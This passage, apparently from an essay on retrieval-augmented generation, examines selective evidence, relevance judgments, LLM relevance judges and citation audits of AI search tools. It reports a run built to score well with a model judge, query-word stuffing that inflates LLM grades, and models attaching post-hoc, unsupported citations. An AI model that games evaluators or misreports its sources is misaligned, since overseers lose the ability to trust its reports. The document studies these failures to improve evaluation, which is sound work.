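A random draw of four from these ten trials would also give three positive and one negative about 11% of the time. A reader who knew the draw was random would be right to reach odds of 9 to 1, even though the sample was unlucky. If the reader instead knows that the system always fills three places with positive trials when it can, and the fourth with a negative one, the selection shows only that at least three of the ten trials were positive and at least one was negative. That is about twice as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so the same four reports should leave the reader at about 2 to 1. One sentence stating that four of the ten trials were positive would be more useful than all four reports, because it would bring the reader to the correct odds of 1 to 9.

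A reader who doesn't think about what is missing can even become more confident whatever the truth is. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes a person who is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. In the first of these cases, the person learns only that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises their confidence to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. In the second, they learn only that it is red, and their confidence rises by the same amount. If the wall is red sandalwood, they learn both facts and their confidence rises to 100%. The evidence is true in all three cases, yet confidence always rises, because the person doesn't notice when they have learned only one of the two facts. Das concludes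 that free evidence is not always worth gathering, since the added confidence could lead the person to accept a bet they were right to refuse at 99%.

Das's argument depends on the disputed view that evidence can include facts about the outside world, not only how things appear. A reader can avoid being misled by treating the absence of an expected fact as evidence, for example by asking why no negative trials appear. This is difficult for a reader model, which usually receives the passages without being told what the system searched or left out.

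People can use suspicion of selected evidence as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an opponent's argument merely because the opponent selected it. People who know a dispute well have probably already heard the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to assume that a one-sided speaker is hiding further evidence. Someone new to the subject has good reason to assume this, and people who ask an AI system questions are often new to the subject.

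### Copies and independent reports

F, the news story that rewrites the seller's page, is the extreme case of evidence whose value depends on the rest of the set. In the earlier example, B multiplied the doctor's odds by 2.33, taking the estimate to 70%. Once the doctor has read B, what matters is

P(F if the drug works, given B) / P(F if it doesn't work, given B)

The newspaper copies whatever the seller publishes, so these probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and F adds nothing. A doctor who treated F as a separate report would multiply the odds by 2.33 again and reach 84%. With B and four rewrites, the same mistake would take the doctor to almost 99%. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested made a similar mistake with repeated tables.

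A report can add evidence even if it has the same origin as another. Suppose a reporter checks the claim with independent neurologists and publishes the story 60% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The story then doubles the odds that the drug works, even for someone who has read B, although its text may be almost identical to the version that nobody checked. A conference abstract and a journal article, on the other hand, may describe the same trial in different words, and together they count as one trial. To remove duplicates properly, a system has to trace where each claim came from.

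### When documents conflict

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle a mixed set of documents. Its dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions, in which several people or things share a name. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but not 1998, which the researchers planted by changing a date in a real document. Each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. The researchers added up to two documents with false answers and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

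Counting documents can't solve this task, because one document may support a valid answer while two support a false one. The best existing method, using Llama-3.3-70B, had an exact-match score of 32.60 out of 100. All the existing methods did worse as the support for different answers became more uneven. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Wang and colleagues' method gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone, so that an answer supported by only one document isn't outvoted at the start. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies read the summary and may revise their answers, for several rounds. On an existing dataset of ambiguous questions, the method was 11.5 points more accurate with GPT-4o-mini than putting all the documents into one prompt. On a dataset of misleading documents, it beat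 an earlier method for filtering out misinformation by 13.1 points with Qwen2.5-72B. On the same dataset, later rounds of debate added 5.3 points of accuracy with Llama. A substantial gap remained on RAMDocs, especially where false answers had more support.

The method is still weak when pieces of evidence are relevant only in combination. A copy of the model that received only D, the retraction notice, would find nothing in it about migraine. It could connect the notice to the seller's claim in a later round only if the summary happened to mention which study the claim relied on.

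RAMDocs also leaves out disagreement between sound sources. Its documents conflict because a name is ambiguous or because somebody altered the text, so a system should either present or suppress each answer. The ten trials conflict even though they are all sound and concern the same drug. A good answer would say that the evidence as a whole counts against the drug, and how strongly. It would not list "works" and "doesn't work" as two valid answers, or discard four of the trials as misinformation.

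### False balance

A system meant to be fair about the trials might show one positive report and one negative one. Their effects cancel, so the reader stays at even odds, although the full evidence gives odds of 1 to 9. If nine of the ten trials had been negative, the full evidence would give odds of 1 to 6,561, and the balanced pair would still leave the reader at even odds. A diversity method can easily produce such a pair, because the one positive report is likely to be the least similar to the others.

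Showing the two sides in proportion can still misstate the strength of the evidence. Two positive trials and three negative ones match the full set's ratio of four to six, but they give odds of 1 to 3 instead of the correct 1 to 9. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two counts, and a smaller sample with the same ratio has a smaller difference. Forty positive trials and sixty negative ones also have this ratio, but would give odds of about 1 to 3.5 billion. If a system can show only four trials, the only selection that gives the correct odds is one positive trial and three negative ones. The system could choose this selection only after weighing all ten trials, and it would look biased against the drug to anyone who checked the proportions.

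Equal treatment is right in some cases. The professor named Michael Jordan deserves a mention even if the basketball player has three times as many documents, because the two sets of documents answer different questions. Equal treatment is also reasonable when people disagree about values, such as over whether a country should join the European Union, because evidence alone wouldn't settle the question. Balance becomes false when the passages address a single question of fact and the selection makes the evidence look more evenly divided than it is.

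Courts settle questions of fact by hearing two sides, but each side can present everything it has, so the procedure is closer to total evidence than to one passage from each side. As Yudkowsky explains the theory, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and between them they have a motive to present every piece of evidence. He thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, and less well on questions with many sides.

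### Searching for everything

Medical researchers who need to know the overall state of the evidence carry out a systematic review. They first fix the question and the criteria for including studies, then search several databases and trial registers with broad queries. They screen everything the searches return, record how many studies they excluded and why, and merge reports that describe the same trial. They assess each remaining study for flaws such as a lack of blinding, and usually combine the results statistically, giving more weight to more precise studies.

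This differs from ordinary RAG mainly in having no fixed limit on the number of documents. Reviewers include every study that meets their criteria, so the tenth trial counts as much as an equally good first one. Ranking affects only the order of reading, and pure relevance ranking is adequate for that. Carbonell and Goldstein themselves considered it very appropriate when a searcher needs very high recall. The procedure also uses D and E in a way that most retrievers don't. Reviewers use the retraction to exclude a study from the pool, and the methods paper to decide what to look for when they assess the others.

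A full review can take a team many months, which is reasonable when a country is deciding whether to pay for a drug but far too long for looking up a birth date. Good's proof implies that the case for reading more gets stronger as reading takes less time and effort. A search agent could do much of what a full review does by keeping a tally of every trial it finds, tracing copies to their source, and passing on the totals with a few examples.

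Even an exhaustive search finds only published evidence. If three of the six negative trials were never published, a perfect literature review would include four positive trials and three negative ones, giving odds of 3 to 1 in the drug's favour. This is partly why reviewers consult trial registers. If a register shows that ten trials began and only seven reported results, the three missing results are a reason to trust the published total less.

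## Who judges relevance

A systematic review team writes its own rules for what to include, but a retriever's rules come from assessors, the people or models whose relevance judgments builders use to train and test it. Training moves a question's embedding toward the passages that assessors marked relevant and away from the rest. If assessors mark the retraction notice as irrelevant to the migraine question, the retriever learns to rank such notices low. Training uses only the marks, not the reasons for them, so a careless habit affects the retriever as much as a considered instruction. Testing has a similar effect because builders keep the version that agrees best with the assessors.

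### Topics, pools and grades

A test collection consists of documents, topics (statements of what somebody wants to find out) and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The design comes from Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) lists the assumptions that made it workable, including that topical similarity can stand in for relevance, that no document's relevance depends on another's, and that the assessors' judgments represent those of users in general. The retraction notice violates the first two assumptions because it is off topic and matters only to someone who has seen the seller's claim.

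In the original experiments, every document had a label for every topic. Modern collections are too large for that, so TREC uses pooling. Each participating system submits a ranked list for a topic, the organisers merge the top documents from each list into a pool, and an assessor judges only the pool. The assessor is traditionally the person who invented the topic. Soboroff, who works at NIST, explains that assessors in effect decide whether they would include a document in a report on the topic, though they never write the report. Judging a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

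Anything outside the pool counts as not relevant. If none of the systems retrieves the retraction notice, no assessor ever sees it, and a later system that does find it gets no credit.

The assessors' instructions are short. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the scale that NIST used for several years of passage searches. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer it, 2 if it has some answer that may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information", and 3 if it is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer".

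The scale grades whether a document is on topic and contains an answer, but not whether the answer is right or who gives it. An assessor who followed it would probably give the seller's page (B) and the news story (F) a 3. The trial report (C) might get a 2, because it describes the patients and the method before the result. The encyclopedia entry (A) and the methods paper (E) would get a 1, and the retraction notice (D) would get a 0.

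A common way to turn such grades into a score for a system is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It divides each passage's grade by a number that grows with its rank, and adds up the results:

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

Here g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ that of the second, and so on. Dividing the sum by the highest possible sum gives the nDCG, a score between 0 and 1. For three places, the best ranking is B, F, C, with a sum of 5.89. A system that shows A, B and F gets 4.39, so its nDCG is 0.75. One that shows C, D and E gets 2.5, so its nDCG is 0.42. A builder who trusted these scores would choose the first system, which never shows the trial.

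### What people look for when the need is their own

People who judge documents for their own purposes use many more criteria. Schamber (1991), in *Users' criteria for evaluation in multimedia information seeking and use situations*, interviewed 30 people who used weather information at work and sorted their reasons into 22 categories in ten groups. Barry (1994) gave 18 academics the results of searches they had requested. They circled whatever would make them pursue a document, crossed out whatever would put them off, and explained why. Their reasons fell into 23 categories.

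Barry and Schamber later compared the two studies and found ten criteria in common, which Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald, in *User Perspectives on Relevance Criteria*, list:

- depth, scope or specificity
- accuracy or validity
- clarity
- currency, or how up to date the information is
- tangibility, or how concrete it is
- quality of the source
- accessibility
- availability of the information
- verification, such as agreement with other sources
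- affectiveness, or the reader's emotional response

Topicality is missing only because both studies took it for granted. The NIST scale covers perhaps two of the ten, specificity and clarity.

Source quality came up regularly but did not dominate. Reliability was the third most frequent of Schamber's ten groups of criteria, after presentation quality and currency, and the sources of a document formed one of Barry's seven groups. Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald had 12 graduate students judge documents retrieved for their own queries and found 29 criteria, including the author's perceived status and the journal's perceived quality. The students mentioned the documents' content more often than either. These are all counts of what people mentioned in interviews, so they don't measure how much each criterion affected a decision.

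It would also be unwise to train a retriever on everything users care about. Another of Barry's groups of criteria was the user's own beliefs and preferences. If a patient hopes the drug works, a retriever trained on that group would show them more pages saying that it does.

Judgments also change as people work. Saracevic (2007) describes a study by Steve Smithson in which 22 graduate students each spent a semester on a report and judged a total of 1,406 documents, at the start and again at the end. Of the documents they first considered relevant, they still considered 82% relevant at the end, but cited only 12%. In a study of 11 students preparing research proposals, the share of references judged relevant fell from 23% in the first phase to 11% in the second and 13% in the last. The students' criteria hardly changed, so apparently they either applied them more strictly or searched less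 well. In *Studying Human Judgments of Relevance*, Anderson followed two experienced academics for more than two years and found that their judgments evolved along with their idea of the topic.

If 82% is typical, a single early judgment predicts fairly well what will still seem relevant later, but it is a poor guide to what a person will use. A TREC assessor makes this kind of judgment for a report that never reaches the citing stage, whereas search agents do reach that stage. By its sixth query, an agent has already read the seller's page and may need a document that would have seemed irrelevant at the start.

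### Assessors disagree, and rankings survive

People judging the same documents for the same topic often disagree about which are relevant. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Suppose a second, stricter assessor gives B a 3, C and F a 2, and the other three passages a 0. If any grade above 0 counts as relevant, the first assessor accepts five passages and the second accepts three of those five, so the overlap is 0.6.

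Real overlaps are lower. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists overlaps of 0.30, 0.49 and 0.36 from three earlier studies, and found only 0.15 when it repeated the comparison on TREC passages. Its assessors had little more than an eight-word query, while those in the study with 0.36 also had a long description of the information need, which may explain some of the drop.

That study was Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, which asked whether the disagreement matters. If three assessors have judged 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to pick one assessor for each topic. Voorhees sampled 100,000 of these combinations, ranked the competing systems by each, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

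τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite orders)

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The 2025 paper gives the correlation from Voorhees's study as 0.890, so changing assessors reversed the order of about one in 18 pairs of systems. The paper's own correlation was 0.897, despite the much lower overlap. The correlations are probably high because a lenient or strict assessor shifts every system's score on a topic in the same direction, and the remaining differences mostly cancel out over dozens of topics.

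TREC has relied on this result ever since, and for comparing systems under a fixed notion of relevance it is good evidence. It can't establish that the notion is the right one, because all the assessors worked from the same notion. In the migraine example, changing the assessor and changing the property have very different effects:

| Who judges, and by what | nDCG of A, B, F | nDCG of C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
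| First assessor, NIST scale | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Stricter assessor, NIST scale | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Assessor looking for reasons to doubt the seller (C and D get 3, E gets 2, the rest 0) | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two assessors disagree about three of the six passages but prefer the same system. The third ranks the systems in the opposite order. Adding any number of assessors like the first two would not reveal this reversal.

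Soboroff tested how much relevance judgments could change before the system rankings failed, by marking documents from the pool as relevant at random. The best systems then appeared to be the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell explained why. In one year of TREC, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, but only 3 had found each irrelevant one. Comparing a system with a random part of the pool mostly measures how closely it resembles the other systems. The best systems scored badly because they found good documents that the rest had missed.

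### Language models as assessors

People are slow to judge relevance, and language models now make many of the judgments. Microsoft's search engine Bing has used models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's method. It gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and the NIST scale, with instructions to consider the intent behind the query, measure how well the passage matches that intent and "how trustworthy the passage is", and then choose a grade without giving reasoning.

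The instruction about trust is odd because the model receives only the passage's text and can judge trustworthiness by little more than style. The human scale also doesn't mention trust, so a model that marked down the seller's page for being a seller's page would disagree with the human assessors, and researchers would count the disagreement as an error.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues compared the tool with human grades from five years of TREC. They measured agreement on single passages with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

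κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement on the four grades was only 0.31 to 0.37. The system rankings nevertheless agreed almost as well as those from two human assessors, with τ between 0.87 and 0.94. Some disagreements were plainly human mistakes. One assessor, for example, gave the top grade to a passage on the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people.

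TREC's 2024 track on RAG tried the tool on new topics. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) report that human assessors judged 27 topics fully by hand, while the model judged all 301. On those 27 topics, the human and model judgments ranked the 77 competing runs similarly, with a τ of 0.890, although τ averaged only 0.553 when calculated topic by topic. The humans were stricter: the model gave its top grade to 384 passages that they graded one level lower, and both gave the top grade to 263. The track also tried two mixed procedures, in which the model first discarded the passages it judged irrelevant and people graded the rest, either without seeing the model's grades or by correcting them. Neither brought a clear benefit. The researchers concluded that the model's judgments can replace manual ones for comparing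 systems.

The 2025 track changed its grades to reflect how many parts of a topic a passage covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes topics several sentences long, which an automated process wrote from groups of related queries. Models from OpenAI split each topic into smaller parts, and human annotators checked and edited the list. A passage got a 2 for covering one part, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. On a topic about sport and society, a passage that ends by advertising an essay-writing service got a 2 because it deals with sport's impact on society.

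This scale gives higher scores to documents that cover more of the question. If someone asked about the migraine drug's effect, dose, side effects and price, a seller's page that covered all four would get a 4, and the trial report, which covers only the effect, would get a 2.

Models often failed to match the human grades on the new scale. The best set of automatic judgments agreed with the assessors on 34% of passages, with a κ of 0.21. Another set agreed on 32% with a κ of 0.01, hardly better than chance, and a set made with GPT-5 agreed on 29%. Even so, the system rankings based on human and model judgments correlated strongly. Both ranked the same two systems first and second, though the system ranked fourth by the assessors was ranked eighth by the models.

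### The case against

Soboroff argues that retrieval and judging are the same task, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model could judge relevance well, builders would use it as the retriever. The evaluation also can't show that a system is better than whatever wrote the answer key of relevance judgments, because a system that improves on the key must differ from it, and each difference counts as an error. If an old model wrote the key, a better new model will score below the old one.

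Human answer keys have a ceiling too, as Soboroff grants, so the ceiling alone can't be the objection to models. A small calculation helps to locate the problem. Suppose that a judge labels a share k of passages correctly as relevant or not, that a system labels a share s correctly, and that their errors are independent. They agree on a share

k × s + (1 − k) × (1 − s)

A relevance judge that makes mistakes can still rank systems correctly if their errors are independent of its own. When the judge is right 80% of the time, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.68, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.74, and a perfect one scores 0.80. But a copy of the judge scores 1.00, above the perfect system, even though it is right only 80% of the time.

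*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) showed how that could happen at TREC. Charles Clarke's team entered the 2024 track with a run designed to score well with the model judge. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the best in pairs. The run ranked fifth by the model's judgments and 28th by the human ones.

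They also simulated what would happen if every team used the judge's own grades to rerank its results. These are the values of τ between the rankings by model and by human judgments:

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reranking by the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best five systems, τ after reranking was −0.40, so the two rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the model's judgments and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human judgments.

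The first column is a problem even without reranking, since researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But correlations usually fall when the systems compared are close in quality, and nobody had a second person judge the same topics, so two humans might not have agreed much better. The twelve reranked systems had also become nearly equal by human standards, so their exact order would be hard for anyone to determine. The inflated scores and the run that fell from fifth to 28th are stronger evidence of a problem. Reranking by the judge's grades did consistently improve the systems by human standards, so the model is a good ranker, but using it to rank makes it unreliable as a judge.

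In RAG the loop can be longer, because a single family of models may label passages to train the retriever, rerank the results, write the answer and grade it. If the family favours passages that repeat the words of the question, as the older reader models tested by Wan and colleagues did, the retriever will learn to supply such passages, the reader model will rely on them, and the grader will rate the resulting answers highly. Training the retriever on a reader model's accuracy avoids part of this problem, as long as the answer key comes from outside the family.

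### The defence, and the results of 2026

Defenders of model judges can point out that people are a noisy standard. An overlap of 0.15 between human assessors makes a κ of 0.3 hard to criticize, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. A model can also judge ten times as many topics, which averages out more of the noise. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), one of the first papers to warn about circularity, offered two more defenses, that the judge may need too much compute to run as a retriever and that it may have information the retriever lacks. The first is weaker now that systems routinely rerank a few dozen passages with a large model. Soboroff accepts the second, and would allow a model to produce the reference judgments if it had learned from human judgments on the same topics.

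Recent work suggests that many of the errors LLM judges make run in the same direction, so they can't be excused as noise. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the NIST scale. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the inflation came from giving irrelevant passages middling grades. The models' confidence was about the same when they were wrong as when they were right, so a builder couldn't use it to decide which labels a person should check. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning also tended to lower its grade.

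The same models did better when choosing between two passages. Their choices changed in 24% to 45% of cases when the order was reversed, but the choices that stayed the same were right at least 85% of the time. Larger models may inflate relevance ratings less, though in 2024 GPT-4o's ratings were also more lenient than people's.

Whether the inflation matters depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026) found a similar upward bias on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese. Over the first ten results, the model's judgments still ranked systems acceptably by nDCG, but not by precision or recall. This is awkward for RAG, where a reader model receives only a few passages and the relevance of each one matters a good deal. The paper describes model judgments as a reasonable baseline when a project can afford only one human annotator. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information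 Retrieval* (2026) likewise cites earlier studies in which model and human judgments ranked systems similarly but graded individual documents differently.

The grades that model judges give are also easy to change. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that these grades shift with the wording of the prompt and the documents the models were just shown, and that inserting the query's words into an irrelevant document can raise its grade. A seller could easily insert those words. Fuller descriptions of the topic, however, substantially improve the models' agreement with people.

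Some builders now take precautions. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026), which covers about 129,000 Enron emails, combines human judgments with a model's. It also checks whether a ranker built on the same model as the judge scores highest, and finds that it doesn't. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) describes another precaution, showing the model some passages that already have relevance labels before asking it to judge new ones. If people supply those labels for the same topic, this comes close to the exception that Soboroff allows. The model then picks up the assessors' notion of relevance along with their knowledge of the topic, so if their examples give retraction notices a 0, it will probably give the next one a 0 too.

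## Evidence that an overseer can check

The NIST scale does not measure how well a passage helps someone check an answer. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks about the migraine drug and is told that it halves migraine days, with a link to the seller's page. A NIST assessor would probably give that page the top grade. The pharmacist can confirm in seconds that the figure is on the page, but still has no good reason to accept it.

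Checkability is the degree to which an overseer can establish, from the evidence shown, that an answer has support. An overseer who wants to establish this has four questions to ask:

1. Does the cited passage support the claim?
2. Did the model rely on that passage?
3. Is the source fit to be trusted on this matter?
4. What did the system find and leave out, or fail to look for?

Suppose the model received A, B and F and cited B (the seller's page) and F (the news story). The pharmacist can confirm from those two pages alone that both passages support the claim. But the pharmacist would have to rerun the system or see records of how it ran to learn whether the model relied on them. To judge the sources, the pharmacist would need to know that F copies B and that a journal has retracted the study behind B, and neither page includes this information. The trial report missed the cutoff, so the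 pharmacist can't tell from the screen that it exists.

### Counting supported claims

Most measures of citation quality concern the first question. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) defines a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to" and the source's name in front. The seller's figure passes this test because the definition requires only that the source support the figure, not that the figure be true.

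Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into two scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced the ALCE benchmark. Both scores use a model trained to recognise entailment to check whether passages support a statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, taken together, support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. A citation doesn't count towards precision if all the passages cited for the statement together fail to support it, or if its own passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other passages support it anyway.

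Here is a count for an invented answer about the migraine drug:

| Statement | Passages cited | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is a daily tablet. | A, E | Yes, A does | 1 of 2 |
| The seller says that it halves migraine days. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A journal has retracted the seller's study. | B, D | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| A large trial found a small benefit. | C | No | 0 of 1 |
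| Side effects are mild. | None | No | None |

Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 0.67. In the third row, B identifies the study and D is the notice retracting it, and the statement would lose its support if either were removed. Treating both as necessary is close to Cooper's idea of a minimal premise set, and it gives credit to the retraction notice, which most retrievers do not.

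But an answer that says only that the drug halves migraine days, and cites B and F, scores 1.00 on both measures. F counts as a good citation, even though it is a copy, because it supports the statement on its own. A more careful answer that reports the trial's finding and adds that nobody seems to have repeated the trial may have a recall of only 0.50, because few pages state that something has not happened.

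### Whether the model used the passage

A passage can support a claim without having played any part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital. The model may have learned this in training and then attached a retrieved page that supports it. The citation would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the page. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped produce it. They use the term "post-rationalization" for fitting a citation to an answer the model already had.

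Some systems do this by design, writing an answer first and then searching for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues tested a model with a better chance of being faithful, Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents in its answers. They gave it real Google queries with five passages each and noted which phrases it attached citations to. Most were only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added one of these phrases, with no context, to a different document and asked the question again. A bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that cited only what it relied on should have ignored it. These are the results for the runs in which the new answer contained the phrase again:

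| Document that received the phrase | Share of runs in which the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One that the model considered relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| One that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than their test shows. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and ordinary citations may be faithful more often. Some of the on-topic documents may also have supported the phrase. The experiment does show that this 2024 model often cited a document because it contained matching words.

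Whether this matters depends on what the overseer is deciding. If the trial report supports a claim and the trial was sound, the pharmacist can accept the claim however the model arrived at it. But people check only a few citations and use them to decide how far to trust the rest. Citations that the model added afterwards are a poor guide to how it produced the claims nobody checked. The model also selected them to support an answer it already had. If that answer was that the drug works, it could cite the seller's page, and if it was that the drug doesn't work, it could cite the trial report, so a supporting page is weak evidence that the answer is right.

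One way to test whether the model relied on a passage is to change the passage and ask the question again. If the edited trial report describes a large benefit and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the report. Removing the passage is a weaker test, because a model that relied on it may still be able to answer from memory. For the same reason, a passage has zero utility if it only states facts the model already knows. A regulator with access to the system could run these tests, but the pharmacist could not.

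### Audits of search tools and research agents

Even on the first question, audits have found many failures. In the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had citations that led to error pages. Few people use these tools to trace an excerpt, so these error rates don't carry over to ordinary questions.

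EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers more typical use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31%, including claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini and at most 24% for the others. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to Radio France but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment was satire, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source. The prompts included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than usual.

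The best recent evidence on research agents, which search many times and write a report, comes from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 14 models 130 research questions and tested whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the specific facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, so an overseer who opened a link and glanced at the page would usually find nothing wrong. But the pages supported the specific facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

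A failed claim was not necessarily false, because the test also counted a claim as a failure when the page didn't mention it or the judge model was uncertain. The method may also have been too strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported:

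| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model given more pages is more likely to mix up which page contained what. More searching gives an agent a better chance of finding both the trial report and the retraction notice, which helps with the fourth question, but in this experiment it made the answer to the first question worse. The experiment covered only two models, and later ones may keep better track of their sources.

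Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, produced very different figures. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on the remaining 1.4%. Xu and colleagues couldn't read the social media pages that some overviews cited, so the true rate of unsupported claims could be as low as 5.3%. For health searches, the measured rate was 5.2%.

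Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% (margin 45% to 69%) of the statements whose citations they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One question was from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that appeared on none of the cited pages.

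Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Those in the second audit came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and averaged 44 words, while most trending searches are a few words long. The audits also counted support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the statement. This second, stricter rule is closer to what an overseer does, since a person who doubts a claim will usually open the link beside it.

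### Correct citations, incomplete answers

HealthBench includes grading criteria written by physicians, so Agnoli and colleagues could also test whether well-supported overviews were more accurate. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements and the score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

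Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations. The pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, the model may answer mostly from memory, or it may write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. The audit can't distinguish between these. Measurement error could also hide a modest relation, because the average overview had only about four checkable statements, and the model that judged support agreed with human coders 81% of the time. Even so, an overseer shouldn't take working citations as a sign that the medical advice is sound.

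Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and the overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness. This is partly because they were somewhat shorter than the responses the criteria were written for. A citation check compares what an answer contains with what its sources contain, so an answer could pass perfectly while omitting the reason a patient shouldn't take a drug.

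An overseer has to check the quality of sources separately from their support for claims, because Xu and colleagues report that the two were largely independent. They scored web domains for credibility from 0 to 1, and the sources cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of ordinary results. However, the overviews' sources were slightly less credible than the top three ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results did slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six criteria.

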